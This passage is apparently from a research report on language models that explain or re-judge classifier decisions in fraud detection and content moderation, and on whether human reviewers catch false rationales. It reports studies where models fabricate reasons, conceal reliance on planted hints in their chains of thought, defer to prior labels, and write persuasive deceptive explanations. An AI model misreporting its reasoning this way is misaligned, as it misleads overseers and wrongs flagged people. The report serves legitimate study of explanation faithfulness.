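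The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the grader's accuracy. The grader agreed with the researchers' labels on 48 of 50 test texts, but the researchers had revised its instructions using those same texts until it agreed on at least 95%. An earlier version had regularly overlooked wrong directions when the numbers were right. The final version rejected a correct statement that having no odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. In one of the malware sets, it also marked every text from the two best prompts as inaccurate, possibly because the texts used phrases such as "larger file size" and it had no typical sizes for comparison.

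Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provide a better check on models from that period. They used a program to compare extracted claims with the SHAP table. When the table was genuine, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and an earlier Mistral Large got between 96% and nearly 100% of directions right, similar to the score of about 97% for rationales the researchers wrote themselves. When the researchers cut the instructions to a minimum, the models' accuracy on direction fell to between 77% and 92%.

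These older results don't contradict the Antwerp figures. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested large models and used equal numbers of cases with good and bad outcomes. Van den Bulck and colleagues included two small models and explained only adverse decisions, which gave the models more opportunity to turn favourable facts into reasons against someone. An escalation system also explains mostly adverse or suspicious cases, so it more closely resembles the Antwerp study.

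Several of the models in these studies are now out of date. The Antwerp study used GPT-4o-mini from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and every language model that Zytek and Ichmoukhamedov tested is from 2024 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's latest model either. The Antwerp researchers used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to check their manuscript but didn't test it as an explanation model. GPT-4o-mini's error rate of 28.8% is therefore a poor estimate for a bank choosing a large model today. The causes of its errors seem more lasting, since the December 2025 versions of Mistral Large and Ministral-14B also invented reasons.

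Tests on other recent models are scarce. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of DeepSeek, but mainly on correcting rationales written by the older DeepSeek-V3. Its main results therefore measure how well they correct another model's mistakes, and a model that does this well may still make mistakes in its own first draft.

A rationale can also match its SHAP table and still give a reader little help in predicting what the classifier would do with another case. *Quality Without Usefulness* asked two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, to predict whether a change to the input would raise the classifier's output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 57.9% of the time with the SHAP values and a rationale, and 53.3% with the SHAP values alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Always answering "higher"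 would have been right for 28 of the 60 cases, or 46.7%. The test had few cases and no human readers, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Text classifiers

The figures so far come from tables of facts about subjects such as people, houses and files. There is much less evidence for the newspaper's comments or an AI company's safety filter.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains each detection. Eighteen annotators rated the explanations, some written by Claude and others by Llama-based models. In English and French, the explanations averaged around 4 out of 5 or higher for both content and fluency. Explanations of misclassified texts scored lower on content but were still acceptably fluent. Some annotators also said that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. A moderator therefore can't rely on clumsy writing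 to spot a false alarm, and the explanation may make the comment sound worse than it is.

The annotators judged how well each explanation showed why the text was hate speech. An explanation could score 5 and still give a reason that had nothing to do with the detection, like the newspaper's rationale about running someone out of town. The low scores for wrong classifications also don't clearly show that the explanations misdescribed the system. If the system flagged a harmless post because of one ambiguous word, an explanation that accurately reported this would be a poor account of why the post was hateful.

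Patil's comparison with word weights comes closer, but the language model in that study was explaining its own labels, so an explanation that didn't match another model's weights was not necessarily wrong.

None of these studies measures how often an explanation model misstates the reasons for a separate text classifier's decisions. The Antwerp rates are a doubtful substitute because each of those prompts named three features and gave their directions. A product like Hive's gives its explanation model no attributions to copy, so its error rate could be higher than any in the table. The newspaper could measure its own rate by deleting the passage that each rationale cites in a few hundred flagged comments and counting how often the score stays about the same.

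## What changes when the second model judges the case itself?

An operator can let a classifier select cases and have a generative model decide them again, rather than explain the classifier's decisions. This second model reads the case and usually the rule, then gives its own verdict and reasons.

The reason a second model gives can then be true of its own verdict but false of the classifier's decision. Suppose the newspaper gives a second model its harassment rule and the comment "People like you should be run out of this town." The model finds a violation because the comment threatens another reader with expulsion from the town. That reason was fabricated as an explanation of the classifier's score, which came from a new account and three complaints. It may well be a faithful explanation of the second model's verdict, but a moderator still can't learn from it why the classifier flagged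 the comment.

### A judge that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the company uses this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers first select potentially relevant content. They have high recall, meaning they miss little, but they usually select more harmless material as a result. Safety Reasoner, a reasoning model, then judges the selected content against a detailed written policy, writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

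An ordinary moderation classifier is never given the policy. It is trained on examples that people have labelled under the policy, and has to infer from them what the policy prohibits. That is why a quotation from the harassment rule revealed nothing about the newspaper's classifier. Safety Reasoner receives the policy as input, so a clause it cites could at least have affected the verdict.

The first decision also needs less explaining here than at the newspaper, where the classifier had already labelled the comment as harassment. The biology classifier's flag means roughly "this is about biology", and whether the content breaks a rule is decided later.

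OpenAI has released two open models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version, and developers supply their own policies for them to apply. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the models' chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. At the newspaper, the model might cite a ban on insulting councillors that isn't in the harassment rule. Software could catch an invented quotation by searching the rule for it, but it couldn't determine from the text whether a genuine clause had affected the verdict.

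The report gives no rate for invented policy language, because its hallucination tests ask factual questions. On its main accuracy test, which scores labels, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Those figures look low partly because an answer counts only if it matches the reference labels under every policy supplied at once. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each, but OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these models, so the model that writes the reasons is not always more accurate than the classifier.

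OpenAI's account is from October 2025, and its safeguards have changed since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes combining model refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection to protect against cyber misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity. The 2025 post is therefore better evidence about the design than about how widely OpenAI uses it now.

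The second model can judge a case without giving reasons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a system in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute.

### Overruling uncertain scores

Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, tested a second judge on fake online reviews. Their classifier gives each review a probability of being fake, and its label stands if the probability is below 0.30 or above 0.70. In between, software searches about 769,000 Yelp reviews for the 20 most similar. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then receives:

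- the classifier's probability
- the share of the 20 reviews that carry a "fake" label
- the distance to the most similar review, and the text of the closest three

Llama makes the final decision and writes a reason. The labels on the retrieved reviews come from Yelp's filter, so a rationale that calls similar reviews "mostly real" is repeating that filter's classifications.

The published accuracy, precision and recall imply the following numbers of errors in the three main tests:

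| Test | False alarms, classifier alone | False alarms with Llama | Missed fakes, classifier alone | Missed fakes with Llama | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hotel and restaurant reviews (about 1,300) | 123 | 85 | 122 | 146 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews, few of them fake (1,200) | 299 | 81 | 51 | 88 | 181 |
| Other products, fakes written by AI (1,200) | 163 | 121 | 41 | 67 | 16 |

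Kostin and colleagues report that Llama corrected between 25.0% and 31.3% of the classifier's errors. But in the second test, the classifier made 350 errors and Llama achieved a net reduction of 181, which means it corrected more than half of them. The percentages may instead be shares of all the reviews that Llama judged.

In all three tests, Llama removed false alarms and let more fakes through. Raising the classifier's threshold could have made the same kind of trade, and Kostin and colleagues didn't test whether that would have worked as well. F1 didn't change significantly in any test. In the second test, calling every review genuine would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the full system. The corrections are therefore weak evidence that Llama weighed the reviews carefully.

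The measures of explanation quality are weaker still. The main measure is the share of rationales that mention the retrieved reviews or figures, which was 100%, 99.5% and 80.5% in the three tests. But the researchers had instructed Llama to mention this evidence and give it priority over the classifier's result, so Llama was repeating its instructions when it wrote that it was prioritising the evidence. The other two measures are the number of facts cited and the perplexity of the wording. None of these measures assesses faithfulness. Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that citing evidence doesn't show correct use of it, and they ran no study with human moderators.

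In another experiment, the researchers reran the system without the retrieved evidence, which comes closer to testing whether that evidence decided the verdicts. On the familiar reviews, accuracy barely moved, from 82.4% to 82.3%, although every rationale in the full system had cited the evidence. Some verdicts may have changed in ways that cancelled out, but the result casts doubt on whether the cited figures decided many cases. The evidence clearly mattered on the hotel reviews with few fakes, where withholding it cut precision from 35% to 20%. Llama cited the evidence almost every time on both sets of reviews, whether or not it made much difference.

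### Two decisions, two sets of reasons

If the newspaper has a second model judge escalated comments, it removes a comment only when the classifier escalates it and the second model finds a violation. The second model's rationale can explain only why it found a violation, not why the classifier escalated the comment.

When the two models agree, it is easy to overlook that the second model's reason may not be why the classifier escalated the comment. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 threatening comments from new accounts and 1,000 equally threatening ones from old accounts. The classifier escalates 600 of the first group and 100 of the second, and the newspaper publishes the rest. The second model correctly finds that all 700 escalated comments break the rule, and truthfully gives the threat as its reason. An auditor could read all 700 rationales without finding a mistake and still not learn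 that people with new accounts were six times as likely to have a threatening comment rejected.

The moderator's screen should therefore show both steps: "The classifier escalated this comment mainly because the account is two days old and three readers complained. The second judge found that it threatens another reader." The newspaper can take the first sentence from the attributions and the second from the judge.

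The main advantage of a second judge is that it can disagree with the classifier. For example, a newspaper's classifier might label a comment "harassment" after three pranksters complain about it, even though the comment, posted from a two-day-old account, thanks the fire brigade. A model that has to explain the label cannot reject it. A second judge can answer that the comment thanks the fire brigade and attacks nobody, so the newspaper can release it.

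That answer is correct and probably faithful, but it doesn't mention the complaints that raised the score. If the pranksters try again, the classifier will flag the next comment too. The newspaper could learn more by collecting the cases that the second judge overturns and looking at their attributions. If complaints had driven most of them, it would know what to fix. It would also have to check a sample by hand, because the second judge can be wrong. In the hotel test, Llama cleared at least 37 fake reviews that the classifier had caught.

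### When the second judge sees the first label

Kostin and colleagues showed Llama the classifier's probability. This can be useful, but the second judge may defer to it. Suppose the newspaper's judge would have cleared "Someone should teach the council a lesson", but finds an "implied threat" when it is shown the classifier's harassment label. The label changed the verdict, and the classifier may have based that label on a new account and some complaints. The rationale mentions none of this, so it is fabricated even as an explanation of the second decision, and it looks like independent confirmation of the first.

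The closest evidence on deference comes from experiments with planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model checked whether the first model's chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

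The hint most like a classifier's first label told the model that it had picked a particular answer in an earlier conversation. This hint changed the model's answer in 650 of about 6,000 runs, and the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in only 35.5% of those 650. The acknowledgement rate was 53.9% for a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key. A classifier's label is neither the model's own earlier answer nor a professor's opinion, so its acknowledgement rate could be higher or lower.

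These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are counted. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models. With this method, the acknowledgement rate was 68.6% instead of 35.5% for the earlier answer, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor. The rates differ partly because the phrase search counted any mention, while the first method assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. Under both methods, models often left out the earlier answer, but neither percentage is precise.

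One of the 12 models was gpt-oss-120b, which OCBC uses to write its rationales and which OpenAI adapted into gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. By the first method, it acknowledged 84.9% of the hints that changed its answer, but only 16.7% of those about an earlier answer. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. The models only had to select an option, so some final answers may have been too short to mention anything else. But a moderator usually sees a short final reason too, so the newspaper would also need to keep the chain of thought to find out whether a second judge is deferring.

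In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested the effect of labels more directly. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, each labelled as written by a language model or by older software. In most tests the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the labels should have made no difference. The models first gave their verdicts with the labels swapped. When the researchers then revealed the correct labels, the models changed between 76% and 85% of those verdicts.

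Asking the models to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, since 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. Only 5% to 22% changed when the models first had to write notes quoting the texts and then decide from those notes without altering them. The improvement may come partly from ties. The models declared them far more often under this procedure, and a tie was usually the right answer for two equivalent summaries.

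The explanations changed too, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues put the average difference at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is surprisingly high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, so it is hard to interpret. Only two of the five models often shifted their wording towards what the labels suggested. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals, so it doesn't predict how often a large moderation model would defer.

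The newspaper can avoid most of this risk by hiding the label and score from the second judge and adding them to the record afterwards. It can also measure how much the judge defers to the label by running it with and without the label. Suppose the judge clears 80 of 200 escalated comments without the label, but finds violations in 24 of those 80 with it. Some verdicts change by chance, so the newspaper should also repeat the run without the label. If 4 of the 80 verdicts change in the repeat, the label probably accounts for about 20 of the 24. A moderator could then check how many of the 24 rationales mention the label.

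### Do language models explain their own verdicts faithfully?

Hiding the label removes one bad influence on the verdict, but the second judge may still misreport its reasons. The best evidence in favour of its explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who used their simulatability test on 18 models, with five other language models as predictors. The tasks included predicting heart disease and whether an employee would leave. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, removing 11% to 37% of the predictors' mistakes.

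About 7% of the frontier models' explanations misled all five predictors, as did about 15% of the smallest model's. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so a reader who believed the stated principle would have confidently made the wrong prediction.

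Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model can. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so explanations from another model provided most of the benefit. The GPT-5 family's own explanations removed 35.9% of the predictors' mistakes, while the substitutes removed 31.7%.

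This result may not extend to the explanation model, even though it is also an outsider. Both models in that test were language models, which may weigh such cases in similar ways. In the comparison described earlier, language models and LightGBM agreed on a feature's direction little more often than chance, so an explanation model probably has less basis for guessing a fraud classifier's reasons.

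The benefit also varied by task. Explanations removed 42.8% of the mistakes on diabetes predictions but only 6.0% of those on moral dilemmas. Deciding whether a rude comment amounts to harassment involves contested values, as moral dilemmas do, so the newspaper shouldn't count on the average benefit.

These findings are compatible with the hint experiments because the two methods examine different cases. Young looked only at answers that an irrelevant cue had changed, and checked whether the model reported the cue's influence. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the reasons a model gave in ordinary cases carried over to similar ones. A model could describe its usual criteria fairly well and still fail to mention an outside influence. A second judge that sees only the comment and the rule is closer to the ordinary cases, but if it also sees the classifier's label, it is closer to the hinted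 ones.

Training can weaken the connection between reasons and verdicts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), by Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, describes training language models to moderate content by rewarding correct labels. In a typical run, the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept their well-organised reasoning, but under the same reward they supported the correct label with plausible arguments that had no basis in the policy.

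Liu and colleagues responded by also rewarding the reasoning, which a language model or a person scored against a list of criteria. For one model on one task, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Reasoning earns a higher reward when it follows the policy and applies it correctly. That makes a rationale more useful to a moderator, but a model could still reach the label in some other way and then write an argument that meets every criterion.

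Safety Reasoner's training also began with rewards for matching experts' judgements. OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought, partly because it wants to understand how the model reasons about a policy. As a result, the chain of thought can include invented rules. Rewarding tidy, policy-based reasoning might remove many of these inventions, but it would also teach the model what convincing reasoning looks like, and could make an unfaithful rationale harder to spot.

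The newspaper can test the second model the way it tested the classifier, by editing the comment. It could replace "People like you should be run out of this town" with "People like you should come to more meetings in this town" and run the model several times, since its answers may vary. If the model keeps labeling the comment as harassment and its explanation now includes the words "people like you", the threat was not the whole reason for its first verdict.

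## Do human reviewers notice a false explanation?

A false explanation can mislead a reviewer about the comment itself or about why the classifier flagged it. Suppose the newspaper's classifier flags the comment thanking the fire brigade, and the explanation model writes that the thanks are sarcastic. If the moderator believes this and removes the comment, the explanation has led to a wrong decision. If she believes a false explanation that the classifier flagged "People like you should be run out of this town" for its threat, she is still right to remove the comment, but she misunderstands how the classifier reached its decision.

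In most experiments, researchers give people a task, show them a machine's advice with an explanation, and measure only how many answers are correct. People often follow the advice when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. But this measure can't reveal a false belief about the classifier, because a correct answer counts the same whatever the person thinks the classifier's reason was.

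### Right and wrong advice

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, and a fourth saw both. The last group saw two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

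ChatGPT's explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. People who read them were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who read the passages (73%) and well above those who saw only the claims (59%). They took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for people who read the passages. But on claims where the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, below the 49% accuracy of people who saw only the claims. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have checked the wrong ones more carefully.

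People were 8 percentage points more accurate when they read a correct explanation than when they read the passages, and 19 points less accurate when they read a wrong one. At those rates, explanations improve overall accuracy if they are right more than about 70% of the time. If an operator's flags are mostly right, explanations could therefore improve its decisions overall but make them worse for the few people it wrongly flags. The exact figures are uncertain because each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations.

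*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger drop among 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for each. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. People working alone picked the right ingredient in 49% of those meals, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestions and explanations.

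Three other designs made people think before they saw the advice. They had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request it. Together these designs raised the 8% to 27%, which was still well below the result for people working alone. The three didn't differ significantly from one another.

A more recent experiment is closer to content moderation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 members of the public to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group of 150 had no AI help. A second group saw one provision suggested by the AI with a short rationale, and the third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help handled two illegal posts, and the AI was wrong about one of them.

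The table shows how often people were right in these three experiments. For people who saw no advice, it gives their accuracy on the same cases.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
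| | Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Photograph only | about 40% | 49% |
| | Advice and explanation | about 72% | 8% |
| | Same, after a prompt to think | about 67% | 27% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion with a rationale | 87% | 46% |
| | Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

The approximate figures for the meals follow from the published averages for all meals and for those the AI got wrong.

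Showing people arguments for both sides helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but in the fact-checking study it lowered their scores by 14 points when the AI was right. In both studies, people who saw both sides also didn't see which answer the AI favoured, so some of the improvement may come from removing the AI's answer rather than from adding arguments.

In the study of illegal posts, reviewers' accuracy fell most when the AI suggested a wrong provision that was close in meaning to the right one, and least when the suggestion was irrelevant to the post. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss a wrong rationale when it seems sensible than when it is absurd.

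### How much the explanation adds to a wrong label

None of those three experiments included a group that saw the advice without reasons. The label alone might have misled people just as much.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the two separately with 1,192 people. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the sentence "This is FALSE because..." for true statements and "This is TRUE because..." for false ones. Explaining a classifier's false alarm is much the same task, although no one is trying to deceive the reviewer. The researchers kept only the better explanations, so the text was probably more convincing than typical GPT-3 output.

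Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. For headlines, a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false ones by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The label therefore caused most of the shift, and the explanation increased the label's effect by a little over 40%.

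When given a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more than other people did. This is weak evidence about trained analysts, because self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge.

Explanations had less effect on overall accuracy in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study of 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so they couldn't do well just by copying it. Each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations.

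On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI gave 88%, which wasn't significantly different. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

When the AI's answer was wrong, explaining it lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

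### A right decision with a false reason

The law questions in that study also show why participants' accuracy can't reveal a false belief about how the AI decided. The researchers had no automatic method that could explain the AI's answers reasonably well, so they adapted explanations of the correct answers from a test preparation book and wrote similar arguments for the wrong answers themselves. All of these explanations were fabricated as accounts of how the AI had chosen, but the researchers still counted a participant who read one and chose the right answer as correct.

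Participants even preferred reasons that hadn't come from the AI. For the reviews, the researchers compared automatic highlights, which estimate each word's influence on the classifier, with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two, but people rated the hand-picked phrases as more useful. That preference was reasonable for someone who wanted help judging a review, but such ratings would be a poor way to choose explanations of the classifier.

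The fact-checking study, too, counted an explanation as right if its final answer was right, whatever its reasoning. Some participants who contributed to the 87% figure may therefore have accepted a true answer for a false reason.

Sekwenz and colleagues assessed reasons that people wrote themselves. Participants had to justify each report, and two trained annotators rated the justifications. When the AI was wrong, showing participants arguments for and against raised the share of correct provisions by 28 points compared with showing a single suggestion. But their justifications were no better than those of people who saw one suggestion or had no AI help.

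A moderator is also unlikely to notice a false reason by reading it closely. When participants in the fact-checking study correctly rejected an explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself (41%). One explanation, for example, called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective when the explanations didn't logically support the label. But "The comment threatens another reader" is consistent, supports the label and is true of the comment. The moderator would need the attributions to find out that the threat didn't affect the score.

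### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept good answers and reject bad ones with little work, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

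A list of influential features rarely offers this kind of check. It may show that the number of senders raised a customer's fraud score, but the customer could still be innocent. A reader who agrees with the listed features may take them as confirmation, and a reader who disagrees may find a reason to dismiss the difference.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did about as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the successful tasks, which were mazes and questions with checkable answers, may have suited cooperation with an AI for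 other reasons too.

Experiments that vary the effort of checking are stronger evidence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation saved much more work, explanations reduced over-reliance. Making the explanation easier to understand or paying more for correct answers reduced it further. People therefore seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, and over-reliance isn't inevitable.

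This may be why giving people both the passages and the explanation didn't help much in the fact-checking study. They could have checked ChatGPT's explanation against the Wikipedia passages, but having it didn't save them time. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages. When the explanation was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages.

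But people don't always check an explanation, even when checking is easy. In the meal experiment, the list of recognised ingredients left out the one with the most carbohydrate whenever the AI was wrong. Participants could have caught this by comparing the short list with the photograph, but most didn't. They may not have realised that the list was worth checking.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to the accuracy of decisions on individual cases, but they allow that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or predict how it will behave on other cases. The newspaper needs both accurate decisions and an understanding of its classifier. The rationale about the threat helps its moderator make the right decision because she can verify it in seconds by reading the comment. But that check will also make her more confident in a false explanation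 of the classifier's score. To correct that, she would need something equally easy to check about the score, such as the classifier's result for the same comment from an older account.

Verification is harder for OCBC's analysts. They can look up whether 97 people sent a customer money, but to establish that the customer is a mule, they have to investigate where the money came from and where it went.

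### Less effort for OCBC's analysts

Zhang and colleagues reported feedback from three analysts after OCBC had used its system for one month. In structured sessions, the analysts said that the rationales reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. Their feedback doesn't show whether they needed less effort because a sentence is easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, which would leave more attention for the investigation, or because a clear text made the alert seem settled and they checked less.

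Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate the difficulty of the task from 1 to 5. People working alone gave an average rating of 3.66, compared with 2.86 for those given advice and explanations, who were much worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people who found the task more demanding tended to do better, and those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse. But reported difficulty isn't a reliable measure of checking. Designs that made people think first averaged 2.84 for difficulty, almost the same as ordinary explanations, and their users caught over three times as many mistakes.

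The analysts also valued the rationales because they "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". This could help analysts find mules they would otherwise have missed, but some of the stated reasons then lie outside their usual experience, where they would have more trouble recognising a false one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may influence analysts' judgement but report no test of whether analysts catch false ones.

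The yield doesn't show what share of false alarms the analysts catch. If they caught only 35%, as the fact-checkers did when they read wrong explanations, the 33 or so alerts they reject each month would be part of about 94 false alarms, and they would have confirmed the other 61 innocent customers as mules. The reported yield would still be 89%. OCBC's analysts probably do much better than that because they investigate each case, but neither the yield nor their satisfaction shows how much better.

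### From the laboratory to a review queue

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public recruited online, and each handled between 2 and 50 cases. Professional reviewers know their subject, are accountable for their decisions and may see hundreds of cases.

Higher stakes should make professionals more careful, judging by the effect of higher payments in the maze studies. An analyst who can have a customer's account frozen has good reason to check, and OCBC's analysts have time to investigate. But moderators often decide in half a minute or less, while the fact-checkers spent a minute on each claim. Kath and colleagues also describe moderators as often overwhelmed by the number of cases.

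The AI was also wrong more often in the experiments (16% to 50% of cases) than at OCBC, where analysts counted about 11% of alerts as wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of judging each explanation. If so, a reviewer who has just seen eight correct flags will probably read the ninth rationale less critically. This is an inference from their theory, since none of these experiments followed reviewers through hundreds of cases.

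Reviewers at work may also find it harder to learn from their mistakes than participants in a study. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, but a moderator may not find out that she removed a harmless comment unless its writer appeals.

Some earlier studies used tasks closer to professional work. Fok and Weld list one on fraud detection and one on sepsis treatment, and people working with AI didn't outperform both people alone and AI alone in either study. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of medical treatment choices in which explanations didn't help people detect incorrect recommendations. These results are a reason not to assume that expertise solves the problem, but they don't measure how often trained reviewers accept false rationales. The laboratory percentages are a poor guide to that rate, especially for analysts who investigate each case.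 It is reasonable to expect a pattern similar to the laboratory results among moderators who decide in seconds from the text in front of them.

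## How can human review be arranged to catch false explanations?

A moderator who decides in seconds has little chance of noticing a false reason that reads well. The operator can correct many of these reasons before she sees them, and arrange her screen so that others are easier to spot. The operator also has to find out afterwards how many she missed, because neither the yield nor her satisfaction with the text would show this.

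### Correcting the text before anyone reads it

A program can compare each claim in a rationale with the SHAP table and return any mistakes to the language model. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* reports results for this repair loop on 100 rationales by DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest version, a language model lists the claims, ordinary software checks them against the table, and the language model rewrites the text. The loop stops when the software finds no mismatch or after two revisions.

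When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the rationales, the number with a reported error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after the second. The feedback named only the feature and the kind of error, and Claude looked up the right answer in the original prompt. A later version of DeepSeek left 14 faulty rationales with this feedback and 5 when the feedback also gave the correction. Up to nine revisions brought little further improvement for most models.

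The checker itself made some of the remaining errors. When a rationale called one effect "slight" and another "minor", the checker could not reliably tell which feature ranked higher. A majority vote among five language models reduced Claude's faulty rationales from 3 to 1, but required five times as many checks.

Editing for style can undo earlier corrections. When the researchers added a component that asked for smoother prose, 28 of Claude's 100 rationales and 47 of Mistral Medium 3.1's ended up faulty. The component suggested grouping similar features, which changed their implied order of importance, or reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. An operator that wants smoother prose should therefore check the facts after all style edits are done.

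The figure of 3 in 100 may be too low, because Claude both guided the revisions and listed the claims for the final count. The researchers did not search by hand for errors Claude had missed. An operator could use a different model for the final count. Software should also delete, or mark as speculation, any claim with no entry in the SHAP table, such as a customer's supposed "illicit purposes".

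OCBC would need little computing time. If every call took as long as writing a rationale, one draft, two revisions and three checks would take 34 seconds per alert, or 57 minutes for a week's 100 alerts.

### When there is no reason to give

A repair loop can't supply a reason that the attributions don't contain. For the students whose three main features all lowered their predicted risk, the corrected text should be allowed to read, "No supported reason found among the main features." This would prevent invented reasons like those some models produced in the Antwerp study.

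Allowing the language model to say that the classifier had no clear reason may not be enough. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, the language model could answer "escalate" to pass a case to a person, but it never did so in 60 investigations of uncertain cases. Software should therefore decide when to show this message, and could do so whenever none of the listed features raised the score. If a rationale still had errors after two revisions, the software could withhold it and show a different message, since the classifier may have had a clear reason that the language model failed to report.

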